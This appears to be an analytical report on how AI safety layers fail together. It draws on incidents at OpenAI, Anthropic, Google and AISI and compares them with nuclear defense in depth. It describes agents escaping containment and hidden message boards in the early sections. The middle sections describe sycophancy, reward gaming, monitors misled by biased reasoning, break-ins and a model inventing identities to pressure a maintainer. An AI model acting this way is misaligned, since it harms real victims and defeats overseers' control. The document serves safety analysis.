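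Another difficulty is that Wijk and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, analyze most of the records. They found that the copies often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that the copies were deliberately lying. Monitors look for simpler signs than this analysis did, but the episode shows how a model can misjudge its own copies' behavior.

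### Warnings that did not reach the leaders

OpenAI's security alerts worked on June 27, July 5 and July 19, but the company's response was too weak until July 19. OpenAI writes that the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July. But others in the company already knew about a message board. A team had seen one in late May, and on June 27 the company's responders had identified one as part of the activity behind that day's alert.

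Part of OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behavior didn't fit its categories. On July 5 responders found a compromised server and treated it as a security problem. They repaired the server, restricted access to it and reported the flaw to the server's maker. The repair addressed only the escape route they had found. An alignment researcher might have asked why the models kept trying to escape, and whether to give them the same impossible tasks again.

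OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post published the same day says they should have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, saying that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### Which failures share a cause

| Safeguard | What happened to it | Cause it shares with other safeguards |
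|---|---|---|
| Training the model to stay within limits | Failed | Impossible tasks, and escapes during training |
| Evaluation design | Failed | Impossible tasks |
| Isolation from the internet | Failed | One server for every agent |
| Isolation between agents | Failed | One server for every agent, with a shared login until July |
| Filters on hacking requests | Switched off | Removal of customer safeguards for capability testing |
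| Standing instructions to stay within the task | Never applied | Removal of customer safeguards for capability testing |
| Review of risky actions by another model | Never applied | Removal of customer safeguards for capability testing |
| Reasoning monitors | Never applied to these evaluations | Treating research runs as needing less protection |
| Security alerts | Worked, but not for the attack itself | None identified |
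| Incident response | Failed until July 19 | Warnings did not reach the leaders responsible |

The clearest shared cause is the way OpenAI set up the evaluation. Four safeguards were absent before the first agent started, for reasons unrelated to how reliable each one was. Multiplying their failure rates would therefore have been meaningless, because those rates assume the safeguards are in place. The case resembles the disabled safety systems at Chernobyl, although OpenAI had never applied some of its safeguards to these evaluations.

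The failures probably also cascaded. The agents that rebuilt the message board on July 8 came from a model OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. The first containment failure may therefore have helped teach the model the behavior that got around the repaired containment. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels and thinks this probably made the message board more likely. It can't know what the model would have done without the earlier escapes.

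Other failures look separate, since the decision to leave out monitors did not cause them. The unknown flaws were in another company's commercial software. Hugging Face had flaws of its own, and some of its users had accidentally published their login details.

OpenAI calls the agents' behavior an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It lists the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages from other agents. On this reading the incident was closer to Reason's holes lining up by chance. But OpenAI had created two of the three conditions by training for persistence and putting every agent on one server. The combination also wasn't rare, because it recurred over two months. Agents reached the internet in May, June and July, and on July 19 a different internal model regained administrator control of the server. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues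 that the models had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May.

A better alternative to the organizational explanation is that the models were more capable than the safeguards' designers had expected. A stronger attacker makes every barrier more likely to fail, just as a hard input makes many programs fail at once. This explains much of the containment failure, but not why OpenAI left the monitors out or why the warnings of May and June didn't reach the leaders who needed them in July.

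### OpenAI's lesson about independence

OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls covering prevention, detection and the limiting of damage, which is close to the central claim of the common-cause argument. Its claim that agents would then have to get around all of these controls simultaneously is too optimistic, because the agents in July kept what worked and shared it. One agent could start where another had stopped, so together they could get past the layers one at a time.

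The new design removes some of the shared causes. Risky programs will run in separate virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each machine and another around the whole cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services the machines can reach. It also warns that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can open gaps, which is Rasmussen's argument about drift. It plans to have its own models attack the system regularly to find these gaps.

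These tests could still miss a flaw that the agents would discover through long cooperation.

OpenAI now has more monitors, but many of their warnings go to the same people. Under the new rules, a monitor that detects serious misbehavior pages the security and research staff, who should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have changed the outcome on June 27 if responders had followed it. It also makes many layers depend on one group's judgment, workload and willingness to interrupt a colleague's experiment. OpenAI is building a system that can stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers, which would reduce that dependence. It would not help when someone answers and wrongly decides to let the run continue.

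### What remains unknown about the organization

The incident supports the claim that decisions inside one organization can weaken several safeguards at once, but it supplies less evidence about why OpenAI made those decisions. The technical report doesn't say what the on-call staff knew on June 27, whether the team that saw the escapes in May told anyone, or who approved the restart on July 7. OpenAI left these questions to a separate review of its processes, which was still under way when it published the report. Wijk and colleagues couldn't answer them either, because their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behavior and not the company's response. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the report contains no reasoning from OpenAI's employees.

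These details would distinguish between several explanations. The on-call staff may have let the run continue because of schedule pressure, since stopping it would have delayed a project. They may have had no authority to stop it, which would be a control problem, as Leveson would expect. They may have seen so many agents misbehave that another case seemed normal, which would be Vaughan's normalization of deviance. Or they may have made a reasonable judgment with poor information. OpenAI's plan to clarify who can pause a run suggests that authority was part of the problem, but doesn't prove it.

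David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI, thinks the problem is its culture. In an October 3 essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he wrote that the company was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its framework for managing severe risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

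Robinson mainly criticizes OpenAI's practice of releasing systems gradually and improving the safeguards when problems appear. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* describes his argument that this approach makes failures inevitable, with the Hugging Face attack as one example. He wants AI developers to learn from nuclear power and aviation. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him asking for "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning, so that an occasional human error doesn't lead to disaster. He therefore supports layered safeguards but argues that OpenAI's culture prevents it from building them properly.

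Robinson's criticism carries weight because he had an unusually good view of how OpenAI prepared its launches. But the model behind most of the attack was never going to be launched, and OpenAI's reports don't mention a launch date as a reason the evaluation kept running. His account is consistent with the warnings that OpenAI didn't act on, but it doesn't establish that haste was why OpenAI didn't act on them.

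An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its record after the incident partly supports this. It blocked the evaluation on July 20 and reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. On July 29, however, it found another copy running. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that this pause lasted two weeks and that its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI says strengthening its safeguards caused significant cost and delay.

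OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

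OpenAI could fairly point out that it acted faster in September. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first internet access that its staff noticed in May and the end of the hacking evaluation, while in September the company announced a much wider pause within about five days. Robinson could reply that the agents escaped again after weeks of repairs, which is the pattern he objects to. Tom's Hardware reports that he also cites a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. That matters for OpenAI's new monitors because an alert can limit the damage only if staff can stop the agent.

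## Other AI developers' errors, and checks that held

The attack on Hugging Face is one case at one company. Other incidents from 2025 and 2026 help separate causes specific to OpenAI that summer from those other developers share.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got past several checks.

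In training, OpenAI rewards a model for answers that do well on several measures, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. For this update it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

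Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions. The results looked good, but none of the tests used to decide launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. A small number of users then tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and launched the update, which it later described as the wrong call.

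User approval influenced both the training and the launch decision. OpenAI rewarded the model for thumbs-up clicks in training and also looked at those clicks when it tried out the new version on users. A model that had learned to get clicks by flattering users would therefore do well in the trial for the same reason. The same problem arises when an AI grader helps to train a model and then scores its evaluation. OpenAI documents both uses of the clicks and thinks they probably amplified the sycophancy. It doesn't say that the trial repeated the mistake made in training, but its account closely supports that inference.

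The tests that could stop a launch were also mostly designed to catch harm that starts with a user's bad intentions, and none checked whether a model could harm well-meaning people by agreeing with them. Ignorance doesn't fully explain this gap, because OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on the model, but their work had not become part of the launch process.

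The expert testers were the least exposed to these causes because they judged the answers themselves. They caught something the other checks missed, although they worried more about tone and style, and nobody identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI lost the benefit of this layer when it overruled them.

Monitoring and response worked better. After two days OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It also promised to block future launches over problems with deception or personality, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression.

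### Exposed reasoning at Anthropic

If a model's written reasoning affects its rewards in training, the model can learn to write reasoning that misleads monitors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore tries to hide this reasoning from its automatic training graders, but it has failed more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's disclosures of these failures ("CoT" means chain of thought, the written reasoning).

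| Models | What the graders saw | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Some of the reasoning | Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether to avoid this |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | A technical error |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview | Reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes | A different technical error, which went unnoticed for a long time |

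None of these errors harmed anyone directly. They are latent conditions, making every later check that uses the reasoning less trustworthy, including monitors, evaluations and incident investigations. One technical error also affected three models.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the leak to several misconfigurations in the company's training software, where messy code had built up over time. It also reports that by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks, each with its own automatic grader, faster than its systems could vet them. People had to judge every task the systems flagged, and flawed tasks piled up faster than staff could fix or remove them.

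Anthropic describes the haste and the exposed reasoning as separate problems, so the idea that haste caused the exposure is an inference. Redwood Research speculates that many groups were building tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for ensuring that every task hid the reasoning. It estimates that someone could have noticed the error in a few hours, and that one person could have built a reasonably reliable check in a couple of weeks. If these outside guesses are close, the safeguard was missing because nobody had been assigned to build it.

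The damage is hard to measure. Redwood Research suspects that other features of Anthropic's training do more to make its models' reasoning uninformative. It also points out that Anthropic's risk report relied little on that reasoning and that the company probably takes more care with safeguards that matter more to its safety case.

There is better evidence that flawed tasks can weaken other layers. Anthropic trained an experimental model on 80 real tasks on which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the situation that led to the Hugging Face attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of its regular models never did. The experiment shows how a failure to vet training tasks could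 cascade into a failure of containment, but because it used a high concentration of bad tasks, it doesn't show what a small share would do.

Some checks in the same training process worked. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and put them back only after repairs. But it also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use too long.

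A release decision also limited the exposure. According to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work instead of releasing it generally. It did this because the model's abilities had increased greatly, not because of the training error.

### Anthropic's break-ins

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026, and two days later Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organization. All three happened in tests that involved Irregular, an AI security firm in Tel Aviv. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding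 between the two companies.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It collected login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer data or other live records. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it identified the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems.

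Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic found the case in August, then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In a longer assessment in September, it said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on AI agents to search the records. Its first explanation was also hasty. In July it thought the models had sincerely mistaken the internet for a simulation, but in September it concluded that their reasoning had been biased toward that belief and that they had acted recklessly.

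In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticized Anthropic for taking about three months to notice an April breach. The office also argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January breach strengthens this criticism because it went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic can reply that it found all four cases itself, and that the first two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. But it started looking because of a competitor's announcement.

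Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. Like OpenAI, it had turned off the filters that protect customers. Its automated reviews of such tests mostly checked a sample of records afterward. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it says this effort overlooked evaluations, particularly those that other companies run. OpenAI similarly explains that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, so two separately managed competitors had both paid too little attention to evaluations.

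The training layer also had a weakness. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practiced on tasks it could not legitimately finish and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other skipped these exercises because Anthropic suspected they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose it and now regards dropping the exercises as a mistake. As with GPT-4o, the tests were not sensitive enough to show the problem, and the company gave more weight to what people liked.

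### Which monitors would have noticed

Anthropic later ran several safeguards on the records of the first three incidents. The results show whether different layers would have missed the same incidents.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that block customers' hacking requests | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
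| "Auto mode", which checks each action before it runs | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| Monitor that reads records afterward | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged it, but only because the model had written about the harm |

Auto mode mostly failed on the research model, perhaps because the attack looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which its instructions allow. The monitor that reads records would have missed Mythos 5 because it treated the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated as true. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions. Each safeguard failed on a case that the other would have caught, which is consistent with the argument for stacking safeguards.

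Three incidents are too few to estimate how often this happens. Anthropic also ran the tests after it knew the answers, and it couldn't have left the filters on during a hacking evaluation. For Mythos 5, the biased reasoning that led the model to continue its attack also misled the monitor, so a failure in training led to a failure in monitoring.

By August 31, Anthropic had paused its hacking evaluations and restarted them with new protections. A program now watches for escape attempts, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers with access to unreleased models must check that the environment is sealed, and should first ask the model to try to escape under close supervision. They must also confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts must state limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access might be false.

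### One contractor and several developers

Google had the same problem. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May 2026, during a test by Irregular. One company had the same name as the test's fictional target, and Gemini got in by guessing a password. It got into the other two with login details it found in public files. The article adds that Irregular was involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The OpenAI incident is probably separate from the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI traced to its own test environment.

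ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that the same problem had affected the other developers and that it had since fixed the known issues on its side. Meta said its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack. Meta's account fits the other cases, in which the models used a connection that someone had left open.

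The contractor, Irregular, is a common cause that no developer could have found in its own records. Each could believe its isolation was unlikely to fail, while the same weakness affected all of them. It's less clear whether one technical mistake spread through several tests or Irregular had a separate misunderstanding with each customer. Irregular's environment was open to the internet, but Anthropic itself decided to run the tests without a live monitor. Google and Meta have published much less about which other safeguards they had in place.

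Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases when it realized the companies were real. If so, the model's training limited the damage, though only after the break-ins. Anthropic's research model also stopped on its own, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack. Gemini's three stops are better evidence than one, but they don't show how reliably it would stop.

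### The UK government's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident that didn't involve a contractor's mistake. It had deliberately given the models internet access to see everything a capable attacker might do, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions that agents took against real people or organizations and that went beyond the test.

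In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer still refused. Another member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

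AISI noticed the problem on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They had no monitor on the evaluation itself. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough. Errors in some prompts also made agents think they had to exceed the exercise's limits to solve it, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

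Unlike most disclosures, this one includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. With internet access open and the filters off, the models' training failed to keep them within the test in about 8% of runs. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 (nine of 43 runs) and 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (one of 35). The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Even so, the difference suggests that a training decision at one company can change the risk in another organization's tests. Anthropic has not yet assessed AISI's records, so the connection with the exercises it dropped is only a possibility.

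The maintainer was a good safeguard partly because he or she had no stake in the test and no reason to trust the code. But AISI had not planned for this protection, and it acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. PyPI's automatic security worked less well, removing Mythos 5's package in less than an hour but only after 15 systems had run it.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

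In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because internal tests showed that the model did not always report its actions accurately and went beyond the tasks users had authorized. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

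Training had failed, but the evaluations detected the failure and the people responsible for the release acted on it. OpenAI had made the opposite decision about GPT-4o 17 months earlier. It promised then to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. That promise may have helped, but no published account connects the two decisions. The evidence was also stronger this time because the tests themselves gave bad results, while in 2025 only the testers' impressions were unfavorable. OpenAI also made this decision under heavy public scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, so it doesn't show how the same check would work with less scrutiny.

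Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was also less likely to give up before finishing a task. Anthropic had faced much the same choice with Mythos 5. Customers want a persistent model, but persistence can also lead it to exceed its limits. This pressure probably affects how every company that sells AI agents trains its models, so even a better-run company would face it.

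Shelving a public release doesn't protect the company from its own use of the model. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI has added an alignment evaluation that can also block internal use.

### How strongly the layers were linked

| Case | Layers that failed or were missing | What worked | Link between the failures | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Training, fixed tests, user trial, release decision | Monitoring after launch | User approval served as both a reward and a test | Both uses documented, effect inferred |
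| Anthropic's exposed reasoning | Training, and perhaps monitors that read reasoning | Later review of the training software | Shared software that no one had fully checked | Misconfigurations documented, lack of a responsible person inferred |
| Anthropic's break-ins | Isolation, live monitoring, training, pre-release audits | Search of old records, months later | Trust in the test environment | Documented |
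| AISI's runs | Training, live monitoring | Security alert, outside maintainer | An outdated judgment about internet access | Documented for the access and monitoring, but not for training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Training | Internal tests, release decision | None identified | – |

In the first four cases, at least two layers failed or were missing for reasons traceable to the same decision or assumption. In the test break-ins, the organizations had left out most of the layers before the tests began, as OpenAI had. These cases therefore don't fit the picture of holes that line up by chance.

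The cases don't fit complete dependence between safeguards either, because something eventually worked in every one. It was often a check that did not rely on the mistaken assumption. GPT-4o's expert testers did not rely on clicks, and the software maintainer's response did not depend on whether the test was safe. Some checks came later than others. Astra's tests prevented a release, while Anthropic's search of its records found break-ins that had already happened.

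The cases also make it harder to treat one organization as the shared cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran hacking tests without the live monitoring they have since added, and AISI calls the open internet access and disabled filters common practice. The contractor linked several companies, and Mythos 5 caused trouble in both Anthropic's tests and AISI's. A company that fixed only its own culture could still adopt a weak practice from the rest of the industry.

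### Why the public record is biased

People learn about these events only if someone notices them and makes them public. Accidents are more likely to become public than errors that a check caught in time, a selection problem that also affects studies of disasters such as Bhopal. Google, for example, said it had not needed to announce the Gemini break-ins because its safety checks had worked as intended, and it confirmed the break-ins only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. If other developers follow the same rule, cases in which their checks worked will rarely become public.

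The public record can greatly overstate how often checks fail. Suppose AI developers make 1,000 serious errors in a year and later checks catch 900 of them. If the public hears about 2% of the caught errors and half of the missed ones, the record will contain 18 successes and 50 failures. A reader who counted them would conclude that the checks fail 74% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because the worst joint failures include the failure to notice. Neither Anthropic nor the organizations it first reached had detected its models. Companies that search more will also appear to have more incidents. Anthropic has disclosed four after scanning hundreds of millions of records, and a company that has disclosed none may not have looked. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says in its headline that Google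 kept its break-ins quiet for months. But Irregular says it told the developers in late July, which would make the delay about seven weeks unless Google already knew.

Most of the explanations come from the organizations that made the mistakes. They have the best evidence, but they also have a reason to describe a failure as a technical mistake that they have already fixed. Anthropic first described its failure as mainly operational, then said within six weeks that it also involved serious misbehavior by its models. It had found the fourth break-in only because it was collecting records for METR's planned review of the first three.

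## Whether separate teams and outside reviewers make layers independent

Anthropic found its fourth break-in because outsiders were about to examine the other three, so outside review can help even before it begins. It is harder to tell whether reviewers make a developer's safeguards less likely to fail together. The nuclear industry has spent decades trying to separate its safety layers.

### Independence as a design requirement

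The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, divides a power plant's protection into five levels, from careful construction to emergency response outside the plant. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it added a rule that the levels must be independent "as far as practicable", so that the failure of one doesn't weaken the others.

Designers have four main methods. Redundancy provides spare equipment, and physical separation keeps a single fire or flood from reaching all of it. Functional independence means the equipment doesn't all rely on one shared support, such as a power supply. Diversity means using different kinds of equipment. Some reactors, for example, have turbine-driven pumps for minor disturbances and electric pumps for accidents.

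The IAEA expects equipment failures to cause an accident less than once in 100 years of a reactor's operation, and the safety systems to fail at most once in every 1,000 times they are needed. If these failures are independent, an uncontrolled accident would happen less than once in 100,000 years. But if whatever started the accident also disabled the safety systems one time in 50, the limit would be about one in 5,000 years, 20 times worse, even though each level still met its own target when tested separately.

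The IAEA doesn't believe full independence is possible, because one earthquake can affect every level and the levels share the containment building, the control room and the operating crew. It suggests that engineers should speak of reducing dependence instead, and it considers how far they can reduce it an open question. It also warns them not to accept a weaker level because the others are strong, a danger Sagan called overcompensation.

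For some hazards, designers cannot add another layer. Spent fuel pools, for example, have no fourth level to control a severe accident, so designers must show that the earlier levels practically rule one out. This is closer to the one strong defense OscarD prefers than to a stack of weak ones.

Even a plant with well-separated equipment has an organizational common cause of failure, because the equipment shares a crew. The nuclear industry therefore adds checks from outside the company. *Defence in Depth*, a report by INSAG, the group that advises the IAEA on safety, includes the regulator and international peer review among the ways to put the approach into practice.

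### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami then flooded it. Three reactors melted down.

| Level of defense | Purpose | At Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures through sound siting, design and construction | The designers had planned for a much lower tsunami |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | The reactors shut down, but the plant lost grid power |
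| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | The flood disabled cooling systems and most emergency generators |
| 4 | Control severe accidents | Operators lost instruments and controls |
| 5 | Limit the harm from released radiation | Japan was not sufficiently prepared for a severe accident |

Separation and diversity did help in one part of the plant. An air-cooled emergency generator in a separate building survived, and workers used it to cool two other reactors. According to SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report* summary, the agency concluded that defense in depth remains valid, but that its levels need enough independence and diversity that one hazard does not challenge them all at once.

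The flood explains why several levels failed together, but not why the plant was so badly prepared for one. Japan's parliament set up a commission to investigate. Its ten members included two lawyers, two scientists and a local resident, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The commission held 900 hours of hearings and drew on interviews with more than 1,000 people. Mother Jones' *Fukushima a "Manmade" Nuclear Betrayal* (2012) quotes its conclusion that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". beSpacific's *Report* shows that the commission blamed the organizational and regulatory systems rather than any individual's competence.

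The regulator was formally a separate layer, but it didn't act as one. The commission called its relationship with TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

The IAEA's investigation put more weight on a widely shared belief that Japanese plants were too safe for a major accident. NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable Says IAEA Fukushima Report* reports that the operators accepted this belief and that neither the regulators nor the government challenged it.

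Both accounts can be true, but they call for different remedies. A captured regulator may see the danger and give way to pressure, so separate funding and stronger legal powers should help. A regulator that shares the company's belief would approve the same plant even without pressure. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) lists the commission's recommendations, which include requirements for a new regulator, monitoring of the power companies and independent investigation committees. These mostly address capture. Investigators from outside the industry might also question its beliefs if they choose their own questions.

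### Two arguments that share an assumption

A reviewer usually assesses safeguards rather than blocking a hazard directly. A favorable review is evidence that the safeguards work, so its value depends on how much it adds to the evidence people already had.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI model has a dangerous flaw. The developer's team tests the model against a list of known threats. If there is a flaw, there is a 10% chance that the list leaves it out, and the team then has no chance of finding it. Even when the list includes the flaw, the team misses it 10% of the time. Now suppose that outside teams of equal skill repeat the work with the same list. The chance that $k$ teams all miss a flaw is

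$$m_k = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^k,$$

and if none of them finds anything, the chance that the model is flawed is

$$\frac{0.2\, m_k}{0.2\, m_k + 0.8}.$$

| Reviews that found nothing | Chance that the model is flawed |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One | 4.5% |
| Two teams with the same list | 2.7% |
| Three teams with the same list | 2.5% |
| Two teams with independently made lists | 0.9% |

The chance could not fall below 2.4%, however many teams used the same list. An outside team that wrote its own list would help more than any number of teams that used the developer's list.

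Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied the same problem in safety-critical software. They call each line of argument a leg. In their example, an engineer wants to claim that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. One leg is a long series of tests without a failure, which depends on an "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each result was correct. The other is a mathematical proof that the software matches its specification, but the proof gives little support to the claim if the specification is wrong. The same misunderstanding of what the system should do could cause errors in both the oracle and the specification.

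In one of their calculations, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The software passes 4,602 tests, and the proof succeeds. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt about the claim is 0.022%. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, the same evidence leaves a doubt of 9.8%, more than 400 times greater.

In a more encouraging example, two legs each leave a doubt of 12% alone and 4.5% together, compared with about 1.4% if the two doubts were simply multiplied. Even this smaller gain depends on a generous assumption about how the errors are linked. Littlewood and Wright describe the link between a wrong specification and a wrong oracle as positive, but their figures make the oracle wrong 29% of the time when the specification is wrong and 62% when it is right. If the errors instead tended to occur together to the same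 degree, their formula would give a combined doubt of about 9%, so the second leg would remove only about a quarter of the doubt.

Extra evidence can even reduce confidence. In another example, the engineer is 80% confident at the start. The tests alone raise this to 99.96% and a successful proof alone raises it to 96.6%, but the two together raise it to only 96.7%.

This happens because the engineer thought there was only about a 1% chance that the software was perfect. In the model, imperfect software almost never passes a proof against a correct specification, but any software passes against a wrong one. A successful proof therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to nearly 4%. Since a wrong specification almost always comes with a wrong oracle, a successful proof also reduces confidence in the tests.

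An audit of an AI developer could have the same effect. Suppose people are 95% sure that a developer's incident log is complete. An auditor reads a year of entries and finds no misbehavior at all by the company's agents. A complete log would look that clean only 2% of the time, while a broken one always would. The chance that the log is broken is now

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 72\%.$$

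Anyone who had relied on the log, such as the developer's own monitoring team, should now be less confident than before the audit.

Littlewood and Wright's strangest example requires near-certainty that the specification is right, and they don't claim that real experts hold the beliefs it involves. They also found no case where adding tests to a successful proof reduced confidence. Their stronger finding is that two arguments can be less convincing than one of them alone, whereas two safeguards, either of which is enough on its own, are never less reliable than the better one.

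They note that two legs sometimes differ only in who does the work. New people may catch a colleague's slip, but they are less likely to catch an error in the specification that everyone received.

### The proposals for AI developers

In the hypothetical organization that is sometimes in a bad state, adding a fourth internal safeguard lowers the joint failure rate only from 2.17% to 1.30%. Adding an outside reviewer instead would lower it to 0.87%, if the reviewer missed 40% of dangerous events regardless of the organization's state. So a mediocre outside reviewer would help more than a good internal safeguard, as long as the organization's problems didn't affect the reviewer.

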